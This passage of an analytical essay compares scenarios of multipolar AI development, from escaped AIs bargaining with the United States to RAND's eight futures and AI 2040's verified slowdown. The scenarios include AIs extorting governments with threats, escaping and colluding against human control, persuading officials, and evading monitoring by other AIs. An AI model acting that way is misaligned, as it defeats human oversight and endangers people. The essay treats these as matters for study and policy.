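This explains why the United States pays something, but not why it pays 75 per cent. The two AIs should have accepted 20 per cent, which is twice what they could expect from fighting. Elara-3 may not know how weak the two AIs are, in which case a generous offer is safer. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) suggests another explanation. In its model, when war would do humans great harm, they have less to fall back on if talks fail, and an AI with strong bargaining power can take most of the gains from a deal. If such an AI does not care about people at all, people can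 end up below the model's baseline for them even when the AI depends on them completely.

A large share also gives the AIs a lasting reason to keep the peace. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) finds that peace between humans and a powerful AI is stable only if the AI would be worse off starting a fight. Otherwise, humans who foresee the attack will try to shut the AI down first. If Agent-4 and Deep-2 had settled for 20 per cent, they would have been tempted to fight once their chance of winning rose much above that. With 75 per cent, they could become far stronger before war tempted them. That margin helps during the first months of the treaty, when inspectors might miss a hidden laboratory or data centre.

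### Would paying invite more threats?

Elara-3 advises the White House to make a deal. It says that dismissing such threats might normally be rational, but Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of them and do not fear retaliation as humans do. This advice is sensible for a single crisis but dangerous as a general policy, because it rewards anyone who can appear not to care about being destroyed. The deal also gives Iran the halt to American AI development that it sought by attacking the data centre.

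The enforcement mechanism also makes the threats more effective. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) explains that the ability to make binding promises can help people extort as well as cooperate. Ransomware, for example, works better if victims can be sure that the hacker will restore their files once they pay. Consensus-1 lets Elara-3 offer the United States a similar assurance, and without it the United States would have much less reason to give in.

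In Veld's story nobody makes a second demand. Once Consensus-1 controls most AI chips, a new AI would struggle to gather enough power to threaten anyone. But for most of 2028, Agent-4 and Deep-2 are still ready to attack if the treaty collapses, and they could demand more during that time. The precedent might also encourage AIs that have not yet escaped to rebel, because they would expect concessions in return. A government might therefore do better to say in advance that it will refuse such demands, if it could make AIs believe it.

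### Who can trust Consensus-1?

In October, Agent-4 and Deep-1 can trust each other because neither can win alone. The same arrangement would not work between them and the United States in December, because either side might soon have a reason to break the deal. Elara-3 might become a superintelligence and destroy the other two, or, less probably, they might develop a decisive weapon first. The AIs solve this commitment problem by building something stronger than any of them, much as citizens accept a government that can punish theft.

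The three AIs trust Consensus-1 because they design it, though even they aren't certain they have given it the right goals. The White House knows about the secret terms but relies on Elara-3 to make sure Consensus-1 will honour them. If Elara-3 were secretly misaligned too, Consensus-1 would serve the three AIs and no humans, much as it does in the race ending of *AI 2027*.

Other governments have much weaker grounds for trust. Veld explains that they think the treaty is narrower than it is, cannot see through AIs far cleverer than they are, and have few alternatives except war. One reader asked why they wouldn't be suspicious when the United States suddenly gave up its advantage. Veld agreed that they probably would be, but expected them to sign anyway because all the AIs would be using superhuman persuasion to urge them to. So we can learn little from the treaty about what human diplomats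 could achieve. Another reader doubted that humans would stay in charge even in the United States, since officials who cannot check an AI's decisions can only approve them.

Veld first tried an ending without Consensus-1, then one in which it protected the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. The final version was surprisingly close to the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, and Veld was unsure whether this reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. The idea of Consensus-1 came from *AI 2027*, so the resemblance is not independent support for it.

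### What did the extra companies change?

Veld expects a close race between companies to have three main effects. First, a company that fears being overtaken will hurry, spending more of its compute on making its AI more capable and less on making it safe. Formal models of races with many teams predict the same. Veld gives this effect little weight in the story because OpenBrain already spends only 3 per cent of its compute on alignment in *AI 2027*, and both of OpenBrain's new rivals spend a larger share.

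The second effect is that companies release powerful AI sooner because they need customers and investors, so the public and the government find out what it can do. Neuro-2 kills four people, but the shock leads to stricter oversight and makes officials more willing to act on the warnings about Agent-4. Veld thinks early release probably makes it less likely that humans lose control or that a few people gain too much power. This depends on people drawing the right conclusion. One commenter thought they would forget four hospital deaths within days, or demand an end to AI rather than safer AI. Veld also thought an inadequate or misguided government response was quite likely.

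The third effect is variety, which could help or harm. Suppose each of three companies has an independent 30 per cent chance of building an aligned AI. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 66 per cent, compared with 30 per cent for a single company. But the chance that at least one fails is 97 per cent. Real companies copy one another's methods, so they would tend to succeed or fail together, and variety would matter less than in this example.

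Whether variety is good therefore depends on whether aligned or misaligned AIs would win a contest between them. Veld thinks an aligned AI has an advantage because it tells the truth, which is easier to defend than a lie, and can usually count on human support. For example, Elara-3 catches up because the United States gives it more compute. A misaligned AI can break laws and act without permission, and it gains whenever attack is easier than defence, as with biological weapons. Veld believes Agent-4 and Deep-2 would have won with more time.

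The number of companies does not fully explain the outcome, because the AI Futures Project scenario also changes several other assumptions. Alignment is slightly easier than in *AI 2027*, the American government is somewhat more competent, and AIs are better at manipulating people. Veld is more optimistic about alignment than most of the team and says this is part of the reason Elaris succeeds. If all three companies had failed to align their AIs, the United States would have had no company to turn to when it shut down Agent-4, even with the extra competition.

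The danger of war also depends less on the number of companies than it first appears. Iran, Russia and China make their threats after the American companies have merged, when dozens of governments can run an escaped AI and all of them fear being left behind. A single company's AI could escape in the same way. Competition may have made the escape more likely by discouraging OpenBrain from slowing down, but OpenBrain was just as reckless in *AI 2027*, where its rivals were months behind.

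Kokotajlo likes the scenario but finds the upheaval and the treaty that follows it "a bit too fast and a bit too optimistic". He takes it seriously because similar things often happen in his group's war games. He suggests that the United States might instead have kept racing and won everything, or that the crisis might have become a third world war. He also admits that Agent-4 accepting its shutdown with so little resistance was a flaw in *AI 2027*. Veld concedes that the treaty could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and chose the peaceful branch largely because it was easier to model. The peaceful ending is therefore weak evidence that such a crisis would end in peace.

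### Big AI

Companies can also stay level without governments taking them over. In Big AI, one of the scenarios by Özcan and colleagues, three American companies are level at the front by early 2026 and two more are close behind. AI agents become useful enough to change whole industries but still need human supervision. They speed up AI research by about 50 per cent, far too little for an intelligence explosion.

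Export controls on chips leave Chinese companies more than a year behind by early 2027. Beijing invests heavily in its own chips but does not start an arms race, because neither side thinks the agents could decide a war. As in Plateau, the study assumes this calm.

The American companies gain power commercially, because they own the cloud services, phones and office software through which people use AI, and customers find it harder and harder to leave. Under pressure from investors, OmniAI stops publishing its best models. Its executives and those of other companies then urge the president to restrict open models, which criminals have used to make fake videos of him and key allies. The two endings differ mainly in whether Europe has an alternative to the American companies.

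In "The agent economy", the United States in effect bans the release of model weights trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, while the European Union requires all AI developed with public money to be open. A European company, NimbusAI, uses a new European data centre to train a model that rivals the American ones at most popular tasks. One American company carries out a threat to leave Europe, but the other four stay. By late 2028 many rich countries report modestly faster growth. Office workers are struggling if agents can do their tasks, while freelancers and small firms that use agents well are thriving. People who dislike the American products can switch to open ones that are only slightly worse.

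In "Silicon blackmail", the United States bars cloud providers anywhere from hosting the training of large open models, under threat of tighter chip controls. The European Commission responds with surprise audits and heavier fines, and two American companies suspend their European business. By summer 2027 there are rumours that the five giants have quietly divided the world market among themselves. The companies put more effort into keeping users and making money than into improving their AI, so the Centre for Future Generations expects their training runs to grow more slowly than in the other ending.

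By 2028 the American economy is growing a percentage point faster, but unemployment is rising and people are protesting. The three companies still in Europe lobby for weaker rules and hint that they might leave as well. The Commission refuses to give in, and within weeks American companies begin pausing their services across the EU. European governments promise to invest in their own AI while they struggle to keep essential digital services running.

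The companies can do this because a breakdown in talks would hurt Europe much more than them. Agent-4 and Deep-2 have a similar advantage over Elara-3, although they threaten to kill people, while the companies threaten only to cut off service. In the first ending, NimbusAI protects Europe by making a breakdown less harmful to it. The number of American companies makes little difference. Both endings have five, and a customer is little better off with five companies than with one if the five agree not to compete.

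It is less clear that the companies are stronger than the American government. Its orders shut out their open competitors, and it could presumably use the same powers against the companies themselves. In Veld's story, the president takes away most of OpenBrain's compute within weeks of learning that China is ahead. The government in Big AI has no comparable reason to intervene, because China is far behind and nobody expects AI to win a war. If either of those things changed, the five companies might not stay independent for long.

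## What happens if several countries or blocs hold advanced AI?

In *AI 2027*, the two AI powers do not go to war. In Arms Race, Özcan and colleagues start with the same two rivals and end with either open war or a tense balance among three blocs. They assume that both governments expect AI to determine military superiority, and that neither can check what the other is building. American controls keep the best chips from China, while Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced chips American companies use.

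### From secret projects to an ultimatum

In mid-2026 FrontierAI, the leading American company, shows the National Security Council a model that independently finds unknown flaws in widely used software. A Chinese company, UnboundAI, is close behind, and America is short of electricity for new data centres. The president secretly brings the three leading American companies together to work with the government in data centres cut off from outside networks. Only about 200 people know of the project, and the companies tell their other staff vague lies.

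China soon finds out. It merges its AI companies into a state consortium, which stops publishing model weights and plans a new research site near the Three Gorges Dam. Chinese intelligence wants to steal FrontierAI's weights but waits for a better model, because it expects the Americans to tighten security after one theft. In early 2027 it copies several recent models with help from an insider who has been at the company for two years.

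By June China has caught up in ability, though it has trouble running the stolen models on its own hardware. It uses them to train new models but keeps them out of military systems, in case someone has tampered with their training data. American officials discover the theft quickly but say nothing in public. A month later they stop European firms from selling China chipmaking tools or spare parts, without warning the European Union. The theft gives China a few months of equality, but by late 2027 it is falling behind again.

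The two countries then try sabotage. In February 2028 an American cyberattack cuts off much of the power to the Chinese site and delays its work by a month. China disrupts the grids near American data centres, but gas-powered generators limit the damage. According to projections, the United States could have superhuman AI before 2029. China's president worries that American missile defences, drones and cyberattacks could then disarm China's nuclear forces.

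In July 2028 the Chinese president proposes that both countries pause military AI, and links the offer to what China will do in the Taiwan Strait. Many countries partly support the idea, and Britain and India try to arrange talks. The United States refuses, saying a pause nobody can verify would be meaningless. In the bargaining model, China is the declining state, and it has now tried theft, sabotage and diplomacy without stopping its decline.

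### Why does only one ending lead to war?

In "Hot War", Chinese troops land on Taiwan a month later, while Chinese cyberattacks hit American military networks across the Pacific. The United States hits back at once. Missiles strike American bases in Japan and the Philippines, swarms of drones sink aircraft carriers within hours, and Taiwan's main chip factories burn. Both sides have automated most of their command systems, so they retaliate within seconds and hardly anyone reviews the decisions.

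When China begins to lose, its president orders strikes on American data centres that support the fighting. The story ends with the United States attacking data centres in China and warning that it will treat any further attack on its own data centres as a nuclear first strike.

In "Multipolar World", China blockades Taiwan with ships but lands no troops. The United States gives China 72 hours to end the blockade. China's president refuses to rule out nuclear action unless the Americans halt their secret AI work, and the American president backs down. The United States agrees to pause some military AI programmes if China does the same, add no new controls on AI hardware and leave Chinese infrastructure alone. China agrees to lift key tariffs and keep selling the minerals needed for chips and batteries.

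The two endings have the same powers, technology and history up to August 2028, but differ in China's first move. In the first, China's landing comes with an attack on American forces, and automated systems retaliate before anyone can negotiate. In the second, China's blockade gives the two presidents three days to bargain while no one has yet fired on an American. Rendall and colleagues also warn that automated warfare could make crises much harder to manage. Retaliating within seconds removes the time for bargaining that preserves peace in the second ending.

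The American president accepts in August the deal the government refused in July, although it still has no reliable way to verify a pause. The only change is that refusing now means defying a nuclear threat. So the lack of verification blocks a deal only while the United States thinks it is safe without a deal. This is a dangerous way to reach an agreement, since the president might have taken the threat for a bluff.

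The third bloc appears only after the truce. The European Union and several neutral countries offer to mediate, and outside auditors move into the main data centres and chip factories, aided by satellite images and tamper-evident cameras. Both sides still suspect hidden sites, accuse each other of cheating and launch cyberattacks, but neither will risk a war over intelligence it cannot confirm. After each crisis they give the monitors more authority. By early 2029 the EU successfully argues that it can't monitor what it doesn't understand, and it starts to build its own advanced AI.

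In "Multipolar World", companies can now improve a model with a small amount of well-chosen data, and the computing involved looks just like ordinary customer use. Governments therefore restrict commercial AI severely, and markets crash. Everyone is waiting for tamper-proof chips, which are at least two years away. The third power emerges from a truce between the other two, so having three powers is not what prevented the war.

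### RAND's eight futures

Özcan and colleagues follow one rivalry in detail, while Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) briefly sketch eight futures in a RAND report, *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*. They chose these futures for their impact, not their likelihood, and tested and revised them in 26 interviews with AI researchers and foreign-policy thinkers. The futures differ mainly in how centralised AGI development is, and also in who gains power.

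| Who gains | Several developers race closely | One developer leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads | The New '90s |
| America's adversaries | Cold War 2 | Authoritarian Advantage |
| Neither | The Wild Frontier | The AGI Coup |
| Nobody, because development halts | The Corked Bottle | Mushroom Cloud Computing |

Which of the two columns applies depends largely on how much AGI costs to build. If it takes enormous data centres, only a few states and companies can afford it, and export controls can reduce their number further. If someone finds a cheap method or a model leaks, many more would have it. In the Wild Frontier, chips and models spread so widely that companies, criminals and political radicals all have AGI, and governments exhaust themselves dealing with them. In the AGI Coup, a few companies build AIs that work together to escape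 human control.

In the Cold War 2 scenario, AGI is still expensive, and the United States and China develop roughly equal versions of it. Pavel and colleagues count this as a gain for America's adversaries because the United States starts with a lead and loses it. Each country tries to deny the other chips and research, and to make other countries dependent on its AI. Taiwan and the South China Sea are still in dispute, and both sides fill the area with autonomous ships, submarines and aircraft. The main danger is an accidental clash between these machines. Pavel and colleagues suggest more openness about military uses, and unofficial talks between experts, which have helped to calm other rivalries.

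The New '90s takes its name from the decade after the Cold War, when the United States had no equal. AI favours attackers because it is much better at finding software flaws than at fixing them. The American government therefore takes direct control of AI development and prevents the technology from spreading. Other countries build AGI more than a year later and take years longer to put it to use. The United States decides who gets access, and its economy and armed forces pull further ahead.

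In The New '90s, Pavel and colleagues assume that America's adversaries have become too weak to challenge it, but they leave out how China might respond before it becomes that weak. In Mushroom Cloud Computing, China sees a similar American lead coming and takes radical action before it is too late, perhaps by threatening to seize Taiwan. The two scenarios could begin the same way and differ only in whether China acts in time. Pavel and colleagues compare China's action with Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941, which followed American economic sanctions. They note that China, unlike Japan then, has nuclear weapons and close ties to the world economy, either of which might hold it back.

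The Corked Bottle begins with an accident, such as an AI failure that damages critical infrastructure. Frightened governments sign a treaty that limits AGI development and lets inspectors monitor data centres. The United States and China sign but secretly keep developing AGI at a slower pace. Inspection is patchy, so each also watches the other for indirect signs of cheating, such as a run of scientific breakthroughs or a sudden jump in economic growth. The treaty keeps AGI away from terrorists and smaller states but does not ease the rivalry between the two big powers. It also works only because AGI is still hard to build and the accident comes early enough.

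The only future in the set built around a major war has a single AI leader. This is weak evidence that one leader is more dangerous than several, because Pavel and colleagues made up the stories to illustrate possibilities. The reasoning behind that future is more useful than the count, since it suggests that a country might fight on purpose if it expects to fall permanently behind, whereas close rivals might fight by mistake, as in Cold War 2.

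### How easily can a rival catch up?

In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Sullivan and Feldman (2026) also describe eight worlds, but sort them by causes rather than outcomes. The worlds differ in whether AI reaches superintelligence or levels off, whether breakthroughs are hard or easy to copy, and whether China is racing to be first or plans to imitate the leader. Jake Sullivan was national security adviser to President Biden, and the essay is about what the American government should do when it doesn't know which future is coming.

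Sullivan and Feldman consider a world where superintelligence is possible and hard to copy. If China is racing to build it, they expect something between an arms race and a space race. The United States might need a new Manhattan Project, and if it won, it would have to decide whether to stop everyone else from catching up. Both countries would have good reason to agree on restraint, but the deal would be fragile because the gains from breaking it would be so large. If China isn't racing, the United States could slow down for safety. Other countries would still be uneasy about one country holding so much power, and China would probably start racing as soon as the Americans succeeded.

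If superintelligence is easy to copy, through theft or by training a new model to imitate a better one, the first country to build it has only a short advantage. The priority then is to protect hospitals, power grids and armies from AI that many others will soon have. Sullivan and Feldman think an agreement between the United States and China would still be hard to enforce but might be more achievable, since both would fear what terrorists and rogue states could do with the technology. Some policies also affect whether this scenario occurs. Tighter export controls, for example, make it harder for other countries to catch up.

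On this account, easy copying makes war between the great powers less likely, because a country gains less by bombing a leader whose advantage will vanish within months. But it also makes attacks by smaller groups more likely, because it gives the technology to people whom nobody can deter.

Governments may also disagree about what kind of competition they are in. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that some states will see a winner-takes-all contest, while others will see ordinary technological competition. A government that sees ordinary competition might refuse talks as pointless, without realising that its rival is preparing for war. By the time the disagreement is settled, it may be too late to build the institutions that an agreement needs.

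### What can middle powers do?

Sullivan and Feldman treat most countries as American allies or as markets for American and Chinese AI. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), by Alex Amadori and colleagues, gives a larger role to middle powers, which are states with some wealth or arms but little chance of winning an AI race. Their model assumes that no international agreement stops dangerous AI, and they are most confident in its forecasts for futures in which AI automates AI research. The leader's advantage then keeps growing, because the best AI also makes the fastest improvements. In the model, this race ends in one of three ways: one superpower dominates the world, a superpower that is losing starts a war, or humans lose control of AI.

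As Amadori and colleagues describe it, a losing superpower attacks when it can see that it will lose, either because progress is easy to predict or because the leader fails to hide its work. The kind of openness Sarah Kreps recommends could therefore alarm a government that had not yet noticed it was losing.

Middle powers have two main ways to pressure a superpower, and Amadori and colleagues doubt that either will work. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could refuse to supply chips or the machines that make them, but the superpowers could probably build their own supply chains within a few years. Some middle powers could threaten to use nuclear weapons. Such a threat is hard to make believable because it is unclear which step in AI research would trigger it, and there is no smaller punishment to try first.

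Takeoff speed affects the first of these threats more than the model's summary suggests. In a nine-month takeoff, a chip embargo would come too late, since the leader would already have most of the chips it needed. In a twenty-year takeoff, the leader could replace its suppliers. An embargo would do most harm in a takeoff lasting a few years, but even then the suppliers' power would shrink each year as new factories opened, giving them, like a declining state, a reason to act early or not at all.

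The remaining option is what Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager", in which a middle power allies itself with one superpower and hopes that it wins. Suppose the ally has a 50 per cent chance of winning and, given success at each earlier step, an 80 per cent chance of keeping control of its AI, an 80 per cent chance of having avoided a major war, and a 70 per cent chance of respecting its partner's independence. The chance that everything goes well is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.7, or about 22 per cent. These figures are invented, but the bet is poor even with fairly generous ones. If the ally broke its word after winning, the middle power could do nothing about it.

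The bet looks better if AI progress is slow or levels off. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) argues for "sovereign AI", a country's ability to influence, develop and use AI in its own interests. But it also considers committing fully to one superpower, which might bring guaranteed access, security and lower costs. If AI is a normal technology, such a commitment is much like joining any other alliance, and a country might be able to leave later.

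Researchers disagree about whether middle powers could become a third force. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that Europe, Japan, South Korea and others together have enough money, talent, industrial data and customers to stay independent, especially if their governments commit to buying from one another. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes a joint project, citing the aircraft maker Airbus and the physics laboratory CERN as precedents. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that an independent AI industry may be a "pipe dream" even for rich countries if the best models keep needing huge amounts of energy, computing power and money.

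Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, advises middle powers not to build frontier models, since they would struggle to catch up with the United States. It recommends that they instead build what a superintelligence would need to affect the physical world, such as factories, robots, batteries and semiconductors. It also advises countries with nuclear weapons to make sure those weapons could survive a first strike, which would strengthen their hand in negotiations. Forethought wants middle powers to use their influence, while they still have it, to get developers to build superintelligence that refuses orders to crush them.

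*How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*, a later paper by Amadori's team, recommends a binding agreement among middle powers, without the superpowers at first. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht examines a coalition plan of this kind, which involves threatening to sabotage an ally's digital infrastructure. He objects that such a plan leaves its members no way to back out and gives any member that deserts a large reward. A superpower could offer one country early access to its AI in return for leaving, and the others would then be weaker and more tempted to leave too.

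### More balancing or more attackers?

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argues that a world with many well-defended countries could be safer than one with a single leader. In a July 2025 essay, *My response to AI 2027*, he points out that the scenario gives the leading AI enormous new powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve. A world with AI good enough to design a plague should also have better air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps and tests that detect infections early. Defenders could use AI to find and fix software flaws, and people could have personal AIs that warn them of manipulation.

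Buterin would still like AI to develop more slowly, but he questions whether the safest plan is for one trustworthy country or company to get far ahead. He would rather spread defensive technology widely and have different authorities run it, so that a single AI could not switch it all off. The race ending of *AI 2027* illustrates this risk, as both superpowers hand their security to AIs that are secretly working together.

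The main objection to Buterin's plan is that the attacker may have a much better AI than the defenders. In *AI 2027*, a two-month lead in autumn 2027 equals about eight years of ordinary progress. A software repair can reach millions of computers in a day, but physical defences such as air filters in every school and office would take years to install, and the attacker can choose when to strike. The plan is therefore much more convincing if the takeoff is slow or if countries start building the defences well before it begins.

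The RAND futures differ on whether defence keeps pace with attack. It does in the future where a coalition of democracies leads, so AGI can spread among allies without upsetting the military balance. In The New '90s, attack is easier and the government keeps the technology to itself. Pavel and colleagues do not say which is more likely. The balance between attack and defence may vary by field, with shared defences working better for software than for biology.

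More AI powers would probably mean both more balancing and more attackers, and the mix would depend on what the newcomers can do. A country that makes essential chip equipment can restrain a superpower without being able to attack it. A criminal gang with a stolen model only adds an attacker. A nuclear-armed state adds some of both. Frightened countries are a particular worry. Leicht warns in *The Awareness Gap* that governments that fail to see how fast AI is moving could leave already volatile regional powers "destitute and desperate". In Steven Veld's scenario, Iran bombs an American company's data centre for much this reason, and it needs only drones to do it.

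"Multipolar World" shows how a newcomer's role can change. The European Union is at first a useful mediator because both superpowers accept its help and it has no advanced AI for them to fear. Once it starts to build its own, the superpowers have to decide who will inspect Europe, which had been acting as an inspector itself. They agree to oversee Europe's AI supply chain together, which gives the three blocs another agreement to enforce and accuse each other of breaking.

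## What would a negotiated slowdown with many developers look like?

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* recommends a course of action and forecasts what would follow if governments took it, but does not predict that they will. In the story, the United States and China agree to slow AI down, make AI research public and let dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. In a launch post with the same title, Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues (2026) call the course "plausible enough to aim for". They put the chance that governments will do something like it at between 5 and 20 per cent, according to 80,000 Hours' July 2026 interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

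In the Plan A scenario, the American government makes only good choices. Every other country has to behave believably, which includes trying to thwart the United States when that would benefit it. Scott Alexander, who wrote small parts of the scenario, explains this rule in *Introducing Plan A*.

### From agreement to superintelligence

AI agents improve through 2027 and 2028 but still need people to manage them, and AI becomes the main issue in the 2028 presidential election. In 2029 the new president offers China a joint set of rules, because advisers insist that China would overtake the United States if only the United States slowed down. Chinese leaders accept because they share many of the American worries and, since they are losing the race, would benefit from an enforced tie.

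Neither country trusts the other, so the agreement has to work even if both cheat as much as they can. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips. Only a few companies design these chips and a few factories make them, so inspectors can check that every chip goes to a licensed buyer. The governments then declare and trace the chips that already exist. Most sit in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help find the rest. Nearly all the chips end up in licensed data centres where each side's auditors monitor the other's work. The monitoring equipment isn't ready, but Alexander thinks engineers could finish it in one to two years. Kokotajlo's team expects the first devices to cost less than $10 billion in total and to add at most about 1 per cent to the cost of a new data centre.

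Data centres that serve customers carry on much as before. Under a policy called total research transparency, those that train new models must publish their records, so that anyone can see how a company built a model and what values it tried to instil.

Under the agreement, companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek train better models from the early 2030s, but only up to a ceiling on ability that the two governments raise together. AI improves at roughly the pace of recent decades instead of accelerating as it takes over AI research. By the mid-2030s, it matches the best human experts in almost every profession, a level it would have reached in 2030 without the agreement. The governments then stop all further gains in ability.

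During the halt, researchers use these AIs to study alignment. At first they don't rely on the AIs being trustworthy. Other companies' AIs monitor everything each model does, and the data centres' outside connections are so slow that stealing a model's weights over them would take decades. Once researchers have AIs that seem honest, they use vast numbers of them to develop alignment methods that might also work for superintelligence. In 2040 governments give aligned AIs the final say over a few matters, such as the launch of nuclear weapons, while human leaders continue to make ordinary policy. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, ten years later than it would have without the deal. If alignment is still unsolved when the halt is due to end, governments can extend it.

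The economy does not slow down, because companies can still make more chips and robots, so the number of AI workers can double once or twice a year. Growth reaches about 85 per cent a year in 2032–33, and governments decide to limit it to roughly one doubling a year. They cap the supply of compute and robots with tradable permits and use the income to pay every citizen a dividend. In the United States, the dividend starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, adjusted for falling prices. By 2036–37, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work.

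The limit on growth also reduces the risk of war. If two economies started at the same size and grew by 150 and 100 per cent a year, the first would be about nine times as large as the second after ten years. Power could therefore shift dangerously even if both countries had the same AI. To prevent this, the governments restrict the fastest growth to special economic zones that all of them monitor.

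Alexander gives several reasons to limit the delay to a decade or two. Agreements between rivals tend to break down, and a hidden project gets more dangerous the longer it runs. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so a university's computers might one day be enough to train a dangerous AI, and inspectors could not watch every machine of that size.

### Why the authors want many developers

In *AI 2027*, rivalry makes companies and governments reckless, yet the group behind it now wants dozens of companies at the frontier of AI. Kokotajlo argues that a monopoly would also be dangerous. If one to three companies did most of the world's work, their executives could choose their AIs' values in secret. As an early sign of the problem, he mentions an experiment in which Anthropic's model Claude was more likely to recommend the better-paid of two jobs when the employer was Anthropic than when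 it was OpenAI. A bias that small could still matter in an election if millions of voters asked the same AI for advice.

Rivalry does most harm when the winner takes everything and nobody can see what the leader is doing. The ceiling on AI ability removes most of the prize for being first, and public research makes a lead hard to keep because other companies can catch up without special help. In the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams make disaster more likely. That model would no longer apply while the agreement lasted, because regulators would set each company's level of care and finishing first would bring little advantage.

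Having many developers should also make the rules easier to enforce. Companies have a motive to look for faults in their rivals' published research, and one company's AI can monitor another's. This monitoring could fail if the AIs conspired, as the American and Chinese ones do in *AI 2027*.

Kokotajlo concedes that having many developers would not by itself spread power widely, because "a dozen CEOs and three presidents" could still run the world between them. Other countries join the agreement and receive data centres, access to AI and a share of the wealth, but Alexander describes them as observers with hardly any vote. Public research is supposed to let everyone else monitor the few in charge.

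*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, warns that governments could also watch everyone else. Under the plan, inspectors can physically tap the data centres that serve customers, and by the 2030s nearly all business, engineering and politics pass through those centres. The plan includes services that keep no record of what customers ask, but it limits those that guarantee this to computing power equal to 100,000 H100s (an Nvidia chip from 2022) worldwide. The limit for services without this guarantee is a million times higher.

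Kokotajlo replied that surveillance would be worse in a race and that Plan A would still work with far more private computing. That is probably true, but each government could trust the deal even if the other's citizens had no privacy, so either could drop its privacy protections without giving its rival a reason to complain.

### Plans B, C, D and S

The authors compare Plan A with four other choices that an American president might make in 2029.

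| Plan | What the United States does | Relations with China |
|---|---|---|
| A | Slows AI down, publishes research and lets others catch up | Verified agreement |
| B | Slows down by a few months and tries to hold China back, perhaps by sabotage | Race and open conflict |
| C, "burn the lead" | Adds safety rules that cost no more than its lead of a few months | Race |
| D, "do nothing" | Lets companies automate AI research as fast as they can | Race |
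| S, "shut it down" | Stops the creation of new AIs but keeps existing ones in use | Agreement to stop |

Plan D carries a high risk of war because it shifts power fastest. Kokotajlo imagines Vladimir Putin watching American companies take over Russia's jobs and fearing that AI could make Russia's nuclear weapons useless "any month now". Plan C adds a few months, too little to change a rival's calculation in the bargaining model. Plan B may preserve the American lead for longer, but its use of sabotage gives China a reason to retaliate, in addition to its fear of decline.

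Each of these three plans comes with a short story in which the two governments can negotiate before they fight. The talks fail because the United States refuses to let China verify American compliance. In Arms Race, by Özcan and colleagues, the United States rejects a pause because nobody can verify it. A government that wants a deal must be willing to accept inspection as well as demand it.

Plan S would shift power least while it lasted, although Kokotajlo thinks existing AIs alone would change society over twenty years as much as the internet did. The authors chose Plan A because they doubt that a ban could last. A later president might abandon it, and the world would face the same choice again with the alignment problem still unsolved. Under Plan A, each year of the agreement brings a solution closer. A hidden project would also be more dangerous under Plan S, because everyone else's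 AI would not be improving.

In a LessWrong discussion, *What’s the plan for Plan A legislation*, one critic prefers Plan S because they find it abhorrent to hand control to AI in little more than a decade. The critic also thinks public anger at AI is already moving politics towards a shutdown. Kokotajlo has some sympathy with this view and thinks Plan S is much more reasonable than Plan C or D.

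### What could a hidden project achieve?

Plan A works only if nobody can secretly build superintelligence during the halt. It estimates how much compute China could hide if it began diverting chips a year before the deal and both governments were competent. A reader's comment under *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the range as 0.1 to 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure lies within it. The median is 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance that inspectors find some of them.

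Alexander puts the hidden share at 1.5 per cent, but of China's own chips rather than the world's, which makes the problem look smaller. If China had a tenth of the world's compute, as it does in *AI 2027*, 1.4 per cent of the world's total would be 14 per cent of China's.

Even so, by the scenario's estimate, a hidden project would need more than ten years to reach superintelligence, because it would have so little compute for experiments. One branch follows a Chinese project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents. The world has about 200 million at the start of 2029, with about half of them used for AI research, so the project would need 200 years to do as much computing as the world's AI researchers do in one. Published research helps it go much faster, but it still doesn't reach superintelligence until about 2044. The scenario puts the chance that such a project would match top human experts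 before 2040 without anyone detecting it at roughly 10 per cent.

Total research transparency helps secret projects, which can read everything the legal ones publish. Under the proposal, legal companies would therefore improve their models mainly by using more compute and rely less on better algorithms, because a secret project could copy the algorithms but not the compute. A secret project could still develop the methods that everyone else had agreed to avoid.

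One reader objected that the human brain may need only about as much computing power as a single H100. If someone found an algorithm as efficient as the brain, a hidden project could run more than a million human-level minds. The team considers such a leap unlikely at low levels of compute, since people have long tried and failed to imitate the brain. But its members had different intuitions about covert projects, and they acknowledge that their estimate is still very uncertain.

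Chip smuggling today shows how unreliable sales records can be. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) uses Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace how restricted Nvidia chips still reach China, for example through universities and intermediary countries. *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026) estimates that smuggled chips and chips that Chinese companies use remotely probably make up almost half of China's AI compute.

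The estimate could still be right despite these findings. Inspectors could find many of the remotely used chips in large foreign data centres, and the smuggled ones will soon matter less. The world's AI compute has been doubling about every seven months. If that continued, the share of it held by chips hidden in November 2026 would fall to about a fortieth of its present level by the end of 2029. The greater danger is that the smuggling networks survive and divert newer chips just before a deal.

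### Would both governments prefer the deal?

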